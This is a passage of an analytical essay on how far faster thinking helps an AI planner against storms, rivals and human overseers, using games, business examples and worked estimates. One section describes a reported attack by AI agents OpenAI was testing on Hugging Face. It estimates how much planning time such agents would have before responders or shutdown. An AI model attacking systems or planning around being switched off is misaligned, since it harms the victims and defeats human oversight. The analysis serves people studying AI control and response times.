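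The results so far don't settle the matter. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September, after another had come third in an earlier tournament. Astral Codex Ten reports that the earlier tournament included questions such as who would win Nepal's elections. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if AIs caught up with the best people and then stopped improving, and would lose support if AIs went on to win by wide margins.

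### Planning past the horizon

Chaos limits prediction, but people still manage to plan. They build companies and win wars even though weather, markets and politics are as unpredictable for them as for a machine. They do this by finding regularities they can rely on, so a superhuman planner's advantage depends partly on how many regularities people have missed. The success of AI weather models shows that people can miss many, even in a field that experts have studied for decades. Markets probably have fewer left to find, because people who discover a pattern trade on it until it disappears.

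People also succeed by avoiding what they can't predict. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so they don't have to foresee twelve bounces. Similarly, the ferry company can sign a fixed-price fuel contract for the season so that it no longer needs to forecast the price of oil. A fast thinker could use its time to look for more arrangements like this, even if it is no better at forecasting oil prices.

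People can also control some unpredictable systems. A rod hinged at its base normally falls over, but shaking the hinge up and down fast enough keeps the rod upright. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust the seeding every day as new errors grew.

Many plans don't need a detailed forecast. Heninger and Johnson point out that it is often possible to predict a chaotic system's average behavior even when nobody can predict what it will do next. Suppose storms stop the ferry on one summer day in 15. In a 90-day season, the company should expect about six cancellations, and if the storms are independent, the chance of more than ten is under 5%. It can budget for ten without knowing the dates. But real storms tend to come in groups, which makes bad seasons more likely than this calculation suggests, and in some systems the averages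 themselves change unpredictably.

When even the averages are uncertain, a planner can look for a plan that works reasonably well in many different futures. Suppose the company is thinking about adding a second ship. It can't predict whether fuel will be cheap or whether its rival will expand, and it considers all four combinations equally likely. These are its profits in thousands of pounds:

| Plan | Cheap fuel, rival stays the same | Cheap fuel, rival expands | Expensive fuel, rival stays the same | Expensive fuel, rival expands | Average |
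|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ship | 900 | 100 | 300 | −700 | 150 |
| Lease one, with the right to return it early | 500 | 200 | 200 | −100 | 200 |
| Keep one ship | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Leasing is best in only one of the four futures, but it has the highest average, and its worst loss is much smaller than that of buying. A company that knew the future could choose the best plan every time and average £350,000. Leasing averages more than half of that without any forecast of fuel prices or the rival's plans.

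Speed helps because good plans of this kind can be hard to find. Testing 200 plans against 500 possible futures takes 100,000 simulated seasons. An analyst who spent 100 minutes on each and worked without a break would need 19 years. A system with a speed ratio of 100 would need about ten weeks, or less than a day if 100 copies shared the work. The search would not lengthen the prediction horizon of either the analyst or the system. The system could still miss an event that none of the 500 futures included, such as the bridge opening in June.

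Speed helps even more when it is used to make frequent corrections. Suppose a week of storms has left ships, crews and passengers in the wrong places, and the errors in the company's information about them double every ten hours. An analyst needs 50 hours to produce a new plan, by which time the errors are 32 times as large. A system with a speed ratio of 50 needs one hour, in which the errors grow by only 7%. If it then takes new readings and starts again, it can keep the errors close to their starting size all week, though it can predict no further ahead than the analyst.

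Measuring and acting take time too, so the error when the company finally acts is:

error = initial error × e<sup>λ(*m* + *h* ÷ *r* + *a*)</sup>

Here *m* is the time needed to collect the readings, *h* the time a person would need to plan, *r* the speed ratio and *a* the time needed to carry out the plan. If collecting readings and moving the crews take 20 hours in total, the errors grow 128-fold with the analyst and about fourfold with the system. They would still grow fourfold if planning took no time.

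Correction also works only for decisions the company can change. It can move a crew back the next day, but if it orders a ship that takes two years to build, it has to rely on what it can foresee when it signs the contract.

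## Opponents who are hard to predict or have fast AI of their own

Unlike a storm, the rival responds to the ferry company's plans. Its managers can change their fares because the company changed its own, and they can deliberately make themselves hard to predict.

### Guessing against a coin

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The guesser wins £1 from the other player if the choices match and loses £1 if they don't. If the other player chooses by tossing a fair coin, every guess wins half the time and earns nothing on average. A guesser that spends 50 weeks thinking before each round does no better than one that always says heads. An opponent can therefore create a limit on prediction by tossing a coin, whereas the physical limits come from the system itself.

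Now suppose the other player chooses heads 60% of the time. Always guessing heads earns:

0.6 × £1 − 0.4 × £1 = £0.20 per round

The guesser first has to find out about the bias. Over *n* rounds, the share of heads from a fair coin has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √*n*. At the usual 95% level, the share has to differ from a half by 1.96 standard errors before the guesser can rule out a fair coin:

0.1 = 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √*n*, so *n* ≈ 96

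After 96 rounds, the guesser has only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, and it needs about 194 rounds for an 80% chance. If the players meet once a week, 96 rounds take almost two years. The speed ratio doesn't appear in the formula because the guesser gets evidence only as fast as the opponent plays.

The guesser doesn't have to wait for that much evidence, though. Against a fair coin, betting on whichever side has come up more often costs nothing on average. Against the biased player, heads will be ahead after 25 rounds about 85% of the time, so the same strategy earns about 14p a round by then. Acting on a false pattern costs more in business, where the ferry company might discount the wrong sailings.

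A fast thinker can also look for subtler habits. A player might choose heads exactly half the time but switch sides after 60% of rounds, which helps a guesser who notices it just as much. But if the guesser tests 1,000 possible habits at the 95% level, about 50 will look real by chance. Keeping the overall risk of a false discovery to 5% raises the number of rounds needed from 96 to about 410. A fast thinker can find patterns already in the record, but it needs a longer record to test more of them reliably.

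When people try to imitate random coin tosses, they tend to switch sides too often. In the 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies against people and won more often than they lost by detecting such habits. The machines had very little computing power, so exploiting these habits seems to require a record of past play more than a long time to think. People who know they might be predicted can toss a real coin or roll a die instead. The rival's managers could pick the day of a surprise sale this way, and they would lose nothing by it unless some days are better for sales than others.

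### What search adds when information is hidden

A chess program can judge a move by looking ahead from the current position, but a poker program also has to work out how it would have played hands it doesn't have, because the value of a bet depends partly on which hands the opponent thinks the bettor might hold. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold only 1,326 hands. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, say that search during play was key to superhuman results in the no-limit version.

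Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) counts Meta's Diplomacy program among the successes for which reasoning during play was crucial. That program reached human level in 2022, a more modest result than those in poker.

Later programs have used search in games with far more hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm built Obscuro to play Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A player's observations often fit a million different positions. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4, and then played matches of 10,000 games against copies of itself with half as much time:

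| Seconds per move | Score of the copy with more time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 1/16 to 1/8 | 56.4% | 45 |
| From 1/8 to 1/4 | 56.5% | 45 |
| From 1/4 to 1/2 | 56.7% | 47 |
| From 1/2 to 1 | 54.0% | 28 |
| From 1 to 2 | 53.7% | 26 |
| From 2 to 4 | 52.3% | 16 |
| From 4 to 8 | 52.4% | 17 |
| From 8 to 16 | 52.3% | 16 |

If the gains add up, 256 times as much thinking is worth about 240 points, or an expected score of 80%. Later doublings are worth much less than early ones, as in ordinary chess. Draws can't be the main reason for the decline here, because only 16% of the games in the last match were draws, compared with 84% when Stockfish 14 went from one second to two. But the last three doublings brought similar gains, so longer thinking might continue to help for some time.

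### When longer thinking makes a player easier to beat

Extra thinking can hurt a planner that assumes it knows how its opponent plays. Kubicek and colleagues show this with a modified version of matching pennies. Suppose the guesser wins £1 if both players choose heads, £2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. The other player loses least by choosing heads two-thirds of the time. Guessing heads then earns an average of ⅔ × £1 and guessing tails earns ⅓ × £2, both about 67p.

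A guesser that is sure of this will conclude that every choice is equally good and might settle on tails. If the other player notices and switches to heads, the guesser earns nothing. If the guesser had chosen heads two-thirds of the time, it would have earned an average of 67p whatever the other player did. Analysing the original belief for longer would not have revealed the danger, because the belief was correct until the other player switched.

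One remedy is to let the simulated opponent refuse to enter the current position and take a fixed payoff instead, so the planner can't rely on the opponent to enter a bad position. If the planner solves this modified game exactly, its new strategy is no easier to exploit than its old one. In practice, Kubicek and colleagues had to use approximations, which sometimes made their strongest strategies slightly easier to exploit. In Battleship, programs that reasoned about the current position won over 80% of games against programs that spent the same extra time on general training.

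A similar safeguard mattered greatly in Stratego, a war game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that guesses the hidden pieces, simulates the results of its possible moves and then adjusts its usual choice. The safeguard is a penalty that keeps this adjustment from getting too large.

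| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Short search | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Full search without the penalty | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search added 123 points, more than half of them in the first quarter of a second. Without the penalty, the same search made the program 362 points weaker than not searching. The program had simulated an opponent that played like itself, and learned to exploit quirks that other opponents didn't have.

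Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. The program had learned by playing against itself to guess hidden pieces and never studied his habits, so it beat him without predicting what he in particular would do. Players also found its opening arrangements less predictable than those of humans and its pieces harder to identify. These are only impressions, but they suggest that the program was strong partly because opponents had trouble predicting it.

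Niemeijer played Ataraxos in two 50-game series of Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side. He lost 26–21 with three draws when it didn't search, and 31–14 with five draws when it did. He already knew its style by the second series, which makes its improvement more impressive, though the difference could be luck. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator, but nobody has one for the rival's managers.

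### Players who learn from each other

Even opponents who aren't trying to be unpredictable can become so when each keeps adjusting to the other. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each and payoffs that they drew at random. Each player keeps a score, or *attraction*, for every move and updates it like this:

new attraction = (1 − α) × old attraction + average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves

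The number α sets how quickly the player forgets. Players choose each move with probability proportional to e<sup>β × attraction</sup>, so they choose moves with higher attractions more often, and β sets how strongly they favour what has worked. Economists have found that rules of this kind describe fairly well how people learn in experiments.

The players usually settled into fixed habits when one's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, but often never settled when their payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Some cycled through their moves, and others behaved chaotically, leaving a move almost unused for long periods and then suddenly favouring it. The simulation has no randomness once the payoffs are set, so the cycles and chaos come from the learning itself.

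An observer can still predict simple cycles, and even mild chaos, by finding similar moments in the past. But in the most complicated cases, so many quantities vary at once that no realistic amount of data contains a close enough match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method. The values of α and β that fit real people's play are near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with only a few moves. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis to games with more than two players, which are closer to a market with several firms.

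So even if the ferry company knows exactly how the rival learns, it may not be able to predict the rival's fares in week 40. A small mistake about what the rival favours today could grow with every round of adjustment. The company's own fare changes also alter what the rival learns, so following a long plan can invalidate the data it was based on.

But in this model, either player can end the chaos by keeping its mix of moves fixed. If the company does this, each of the rival's attractions approaches a constant value, the average payoff divided by α. With α at 0.1, the remaining gap shrinks by 10% each round. Publishing fares for the whole season could therefore make the rival much easier to predict, but the rival can then choose its best reply to fares that the company has promised not to change.

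### An AI chief executive against a human with AI advisers

The examples so far compare a fast AI with people working without AI. Barak and Edelman consider this the wrong comparison, because people facing a powerful AI would have AI tools too. They distinguish "short-term" AI, which does tasks that someone can judge on their merits, from "long-term" AI, which pursues its own strategy over years. They argue that a long-term AI would have to outperform people using short-term AI to win control.

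They imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The human's advisers can simulate decisions and recommend one, but they have to explain how it would improve something she can understand, such as market share. For example, they might suggest selling a product at a loss to win customers. The AI chief executive can follow a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it, though the company's owners would have to trust the AI blindly.

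Barak and Edelman doubt elaborate strategies, so they expect little from plans that nobody can explain. They also argue that a good plan is usually easier to check than to find. Discovering quantum mechanics took humanity thousands of years, yet undergraduates can now learn it. If advisers can explain most good plans, the human-led company loses little by rejecting the rest.

This argument is weakest for the plans that matter most here. Barak and Edelman define a long-term strategy as one that nobody can assess with confidence before carrying it out. An adviser can explain a ten-year plan clearly without giving its human boss any reliable way to check it. The AI chief executive can't test the plan in advance either, which reduces its advantage too.

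The strongest reply is that AI assistance helps only as fast as people can absorb and approve it. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, and that in a system for flying drones this can be the human. Suppose each business decision needs 30 hours of human-equivalent analysis. AI advisers with a speed ratio of 50 finish in 36 minutes, but a human executive needs two hours to read their proposal, question them and decide. She can approve 20 proposals in a 40-hour week, however fast the advisers become. An AI chief executive working day and night at the same speed could make 280 such decisions a week.

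She could approve proposals without reading them, but then her company would differ from the other one mainly in name. Chess shows how little a human may eventually add to a team with an AI. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that teams of humans and programs used to beat programs alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now be unnecessary.

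The delay matters more when there are more decisions worth making in a given time. If the ferry company faces five important choices a week, a human with advisers can handle all of them. Their two-hour review would be too slow during a cyberattack in which the situation changes every few minutes. In Barak and Edelman's comparison, humans therefore do best in slow contests, provided they can trust the advice.

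### How opponents can leave less time to think

The rival can also shorten the move interval, which reduces the company's thinking budget. It can let one manager change fares without waiting for the weekly meeting, write an automatic rule, or buy a fast AI of its own. In the last row of this table, the rival's AI has a speed ratio of 25 and does 24 hours of human-equivalent thinking before each reply:

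| The rival's arrangement | Time to reply | Company's thinking budget at *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly meeting | 1 week | 50 weeks |
| One manager decides daily | 1 day | 50 days |
| Its own AI, with a speed ratio of 25 | 58 minutes | 48 hours |
| Automatic rule | 1 minute | 50 minutes |

Delegation is the oldest of these methods. Sandberg points out that empires gave power to local governors because a province could rebel and dig in before troops arrived from the capital. The governors could respond quickly, but they could also rebel themselves. The ferry manager is unlikely to rebel, but a hasty fare cut on one route might undermine the other managers' plans.

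An automatic rule is a decision made in advance. Sandberg describes such prepared actions as especially useful when there is time to act but not to deliberate. Stock exchanges, for example, use "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply. A rule works only if its trigger reliably separates real emergencies from everything else. Suppose the rival faces a serious fare attack in two weeks in every 100, and its trigger detects 90% of attacks but also goes off in 5% of ordinary weeks. Over 100 weeks it will produce about 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the rival's responses will be mistakes.

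A rule may also miss an attack that the people who wrote it didn't imagine. The rule answers within a minute but may stay the same for months, which gives a fast opponent a long time to search for weaknesses. For example, if the rival automatically matches every cut, the company could lower its fares on a sailing where it carries few passengers and the rival carries many. The 50 minutes in the table cover only the thinking the company can do between its move and the automatic reply.

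Predictability can also help an opponent. A player who reveals a choice in matching pennies loses, but a rival with a rule of always matching fare cuts can discourage them. On the earlier figures, the company would lose £40,000 by cutting its fares if the rival were certain to match the cut, so it would keep them unchanged. The rule protects the rival only if the company knows about it and believes it.

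With its own fast AI, the rival can respond to situations that no rule covers. The company's system still does twice as much thinking in the same time, but it no longer has 50 weeks to prepare against a human committee. The rival has to either let its AI set fares before anyone can review them or accept the delays of human approval. It also has to pay for the speed. Sandberg expects competitors to stop buying speed when the extra cost exceeds the gain, but where the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, they may spend well beyond that point and neglect safety.

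Some decisions are too dangerous to speed up in this way. According to Sandberg, a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. A fast system could do more thinking in those five minutes, but it would still have only five minutes of new evidence about whether the launch was an accident.

Opponents could instead ask a regulator to slow everyone down, as some have proposed for high-frequency trading. If the law required two weeks' notice of any fare change, the rival's managers would have time to study the company's plans and reply. The company's system would get 100 weeks of thinking time in those two weeks, so it could still plan ahead but could no longer react quickly. The managers would probably still gain more from the delay, because their first few days of thought are more useful than the system's second year.

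## Two worked estimates: a security incident and a year of business competition

How much a fast thinker gains from an opponent's delay depends on how long the delay lasts and what there is to think about in the meantime. Security staff may respond to an attack within hours or days, while a company may make its main decisions once a quarter. Both estimates assume that the AI thinks 20 times as fast as its opponent, because nobody has published timings of people and AI systems on matched tasks of either kind.

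### How long the responders took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and said so publicly on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the same dates.

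These are the thinking budgets that a system with a speed ratio of 20 would have had:

| Interval | Length | Thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| The attack itself, 11 to 13 July | 2 days | 40 days |
| Start of the attack to Hugging Face's disclosure, 11 to 16 July | 5 days | 100 days |
| Disclosure to OpenAI's discovery, 16 to 20 July | 4 days | 80 days |
| Start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery, 11 to 20 July | 9 days | 180 days |
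| An alert at OpenAI to the first tests stopped, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | 4.6 days |

The attack's two-day length doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI responded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. They don't know why so many ended then, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

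The right interval also depends on whose action matters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the attack and responded "earlier this week". The disclosure came out on a Thursday, so Hugging Face acted between two and five days after the attack began. A planner that cared only about being switched off would have had longer, because OpenAI didn't start stopping the tests until 19 July. The alert that prompted this concerned other activity by OpenAI's agents, so without it the delay might have been even longer.

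### From 100 days of thinking to nine

Suppose the move interval is five days, the longest that Hugging Face can have taken. The planner then has 20 × 120 hours, or 2,400 hours of thinking. Three discounts reduce this, and their sizes are all assumptions:

- **Waiting.** For half of the interval, the planner can't do anything useful until it sees the result of an earlier action. That leaves 1,200 hours.
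- **Reliability.** Half of the remaining time goes on parts of the plan that turn out to be wrong and need redoing, which leaves 600 hours, or 75 working days of eight hours. This assumes that the planner notices its mistakes.
- **Diminishing returns.** The value of thinking grows with the square root of the time spent, as the precision of the ferry company's simulations did.

The calculation is:

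sound days = speed ratio × interval in hours × share not lost to waiting × share that survives checking ÷ 8

effective days = (sound days)<sup>*k*</sup>

An effective day is the improvement a plan gets from the first day of sound thinking. With *k* at 0.5, which means taking the square root, the 75 sound days are worth √75, or about 8.7 effective days. The same system running at human speed would have had 1.9 effective days, so thinking 20 times faster makes its preparation about 4.5 times as valuable.

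Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High | Effective days at low | Effective days at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move interval | Incident dates | 5.6 hours | 5 days | 9 days | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Diminishing returns (*k*) | Assumed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 20.5 |
| Speed ratio | Assumed | 5 | 20 | 50 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| Share not lost to waiting | Assumed | 20% | 50% | 80% | 5.5 | 11.0 |
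| Share that survives checking | Assumed | 25% | 50% | 80% | 6.1 | 11.0 |

The move interval changes the answer most, by a factor of 6.2 between its low and high values. The low value is for a defender whose alarm goes off as soon as the attack starts and who responds as quickly as OpenAI did on 19 July. The rate of diminishing returns changes the answer by a factor of 5.6, and nobody has measured that rate for this kind of planning. A tenfold difference in the speed ratio changes the answer by a factor of only 3.2.

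The planner gets about 1.4 hours of sound thinking if every input takes its low value, and 114 effective days if every input takes its high value. That range is too wide to show whether such a system would have outplanned the responders, but the estimate suggests that they could have reduced its advantage most by acting sooner.

### How quickly firms decide and learn

At a speed ratio of 20, an AI-run firm can do five years of thinking each quarter. But it gets only four sets of quarterly results a year, and the last arrives too late to affect that year's decisions.

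A rival that decides every quarter is fairly quick. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied major decisions at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, such as whether to form an alliance or develop a new product. She measured the time from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Four firms took 1.5 to 4 months, and the other four took 6 to 18. An AI with a speed ratio of 20 could do 2.5 years of thinking during the shortest of these decisions and 30 years during the longest.

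Competitors can also be slow to respond to a move that everyone can see. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Speed Kills* (2016) gives the example of Vanilla Coke, which Coca-Cola launched in May 2002. PepsiCo took 15 months to copy it, and by August 2003, 29% of American households had bought Vanilla Coke. Coca-Cola benefited from this delay without a superhuman planner, so if an AI-run firm did equally well against a slow rival, its success would be weak evidence that its faster thinking had helped.

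The quick firms in Eisenhardt's study considered more alternatives than the slow firms and often used more information. This was mainly up-to-date reports on their own operations and their competitors, rather than forecasts. She links quick decisions to better performance, but eight firms in one industry are too few to establish that speed was the cause.

McKinsey's *Why accelerated resource allocation matters in the age of AI* reports a similar pattern from a survey of more than 1,200 executives and managers. Companies whose staff describe them as first movers adjust their spending more often in response to results, but they aren't necessarily better at predicting the future. These are people's opinions of their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on resource allocation. The firm also says some projects need a review every month and others every six months, which gives a plausible range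 for how often a company can learn from its results.

### What five years of thinking per quarter might earn

Suppose two firms each start the year earning £1 million a quarter less than they would with the best possible decisions. Each quarter's results show the human-led firm how to remove 30% of its remaining loss. Over the year, it loses:

£1 million × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) = £2.53 million

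The AI-run firm prepares better before the year begins. Suppose each doubling of thinking time removes 5% of the remaining loss, after allowing for plans that fail because of mistakes. Twenty times as much thinking is 4.3 doublings, so the firm starts with a loss of 0.95<sup>4.3</sup>, or about 80% of its rival's. It also designs better trials, so each quarter's results let it remove 40% of the remaining loss. Over the year, it loses:

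£0.80 million × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = £1.74 million

The AI-run firm therefore ends the year about £790,000 ahead. Apart from the quarterly timing, which defines the case, every number in this calculation is an assumption. The next table changes them one at a time, using McKinsey's range of one to six months for how often each firm can learn and act:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | AI-run firm's lead at low | Lead at high |
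|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed ratio | 5 | 20 | 50 | £600,000 | £900,000 |
| Loss removed by each doubling of thinking | 1% | 5% | 10% | £450,000 | £1,150,000 |
| Loss the AI-run firm removes after each set of results | 30% | 40% | 60% | £500,000 | £1,230,000 |
| How often the AI-run firm gets results | Every 6 months | Quarterly | Monthly | −£30,000 | £1,870,000 |
| How often the human-led firm gets results and acts on them | Monthly | Quarterly | Every 6 months | −£650,000 | £1,660,000 |

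The timing of results matters far more than the speed ratio. A human-led firm that learns from its results every month finishes £650,000 ahead of an AI-run firm that thinks 20 times faster but learns only every quarter. Increasing the AI's speed ratio from 20 to 10,000 would add about £640,000 to its lead, while getting results monthly would add about £1.08 million.

Monthly results probably help less than this, because a month's sales are a noisier guide than a quarter's. In some markets, all firms also have to follow the same timetable. If both firms get monthly results, the AI-run firm's lead is only about £430,000, because its rival also corrects mistakes sooner.

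### What changes between days and a year

A longer delay helps the planner in the security incident because it gives the planner more time, and the estimate assumes that the planner can use half of it. The AI-run firm may run out of useful things to think about long before the quarter ends, so it would rather have its results sooner.

Increasing the speed ratio from 5 to 50 multiplies the value of preparation in the incident by 3.2 but multiplies the firm's lead by only 1.5. The responders can reduce the planner's advantage by acting sooner, and the human-led firm can reduce its rival's by learning from its results more often.

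The incident's dates come from a real event, but the £790,000 is only an illustration. The ranking of the inputs is more robust than that figure. Even if each doubling of thinking removed as much as 20% of the remaining loss, the AI-run firm's lead would vary less with that input than with the timing of either firm's results.

### Mistakes that make these estimates too high or too low

Adding agents increases throughput, but it does not make any one agent think faster. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had a speed ratio of 20 and ran for two days, the longest single chain of reasoning would have been 40 days. Together, the agents would have done 28,000 days of thinking, or about 77 years, though that total is probably too high because, according to Forlini, they joined gradually.

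Having a lot of time to think also doesn't guarantee foresight. OpenAI's staff responded differently to three alerts about its agents. On 27 June, they investigated and decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, they took the affected system offline the same day, and on 19 July they began stopping the tests after five and a half hours. A planner that had spent 100 days studying the June response would still have had only one example, and might well have expected the staff to let the July tests continue.

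Opponents can change their pace, too. After the attack, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyse the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days. Suppose these changes let Hugging Face act within an hour. At a speed ratio of 20, the planner's budget would fall from 2,400 hours to 20, and the same discounts for waiting and reliability would leave the planner five hours. An estimate based on the July dates would then be far too high.

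An estimate can come out too low if it discounts for the same failures twice. A speed ratio measured on matched tasks already accounts for failed attempts. In the example of the analyst and the break-in, multiplying the slower system's ratio of 7.8 by 75%, because three in four attempts passed, would wrongly reduce it to 5.9. The reliability discount in the incident should therefore cover only the extra mistakes the system makes when it combines many short tasks into a long plan.

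The same error is easy to make with waiting time in the business estimate. The calculation already allows for slow feedback by giving the firm only four sets of results. Applying Amdahl's law as well, or halving the thinking time because the firm spends so long waiting, would count that delay twice. Halving the thinking time would cut the firm's estimated lead from £790,000 to about £700,000 without any new reason to think the firm would do worse.
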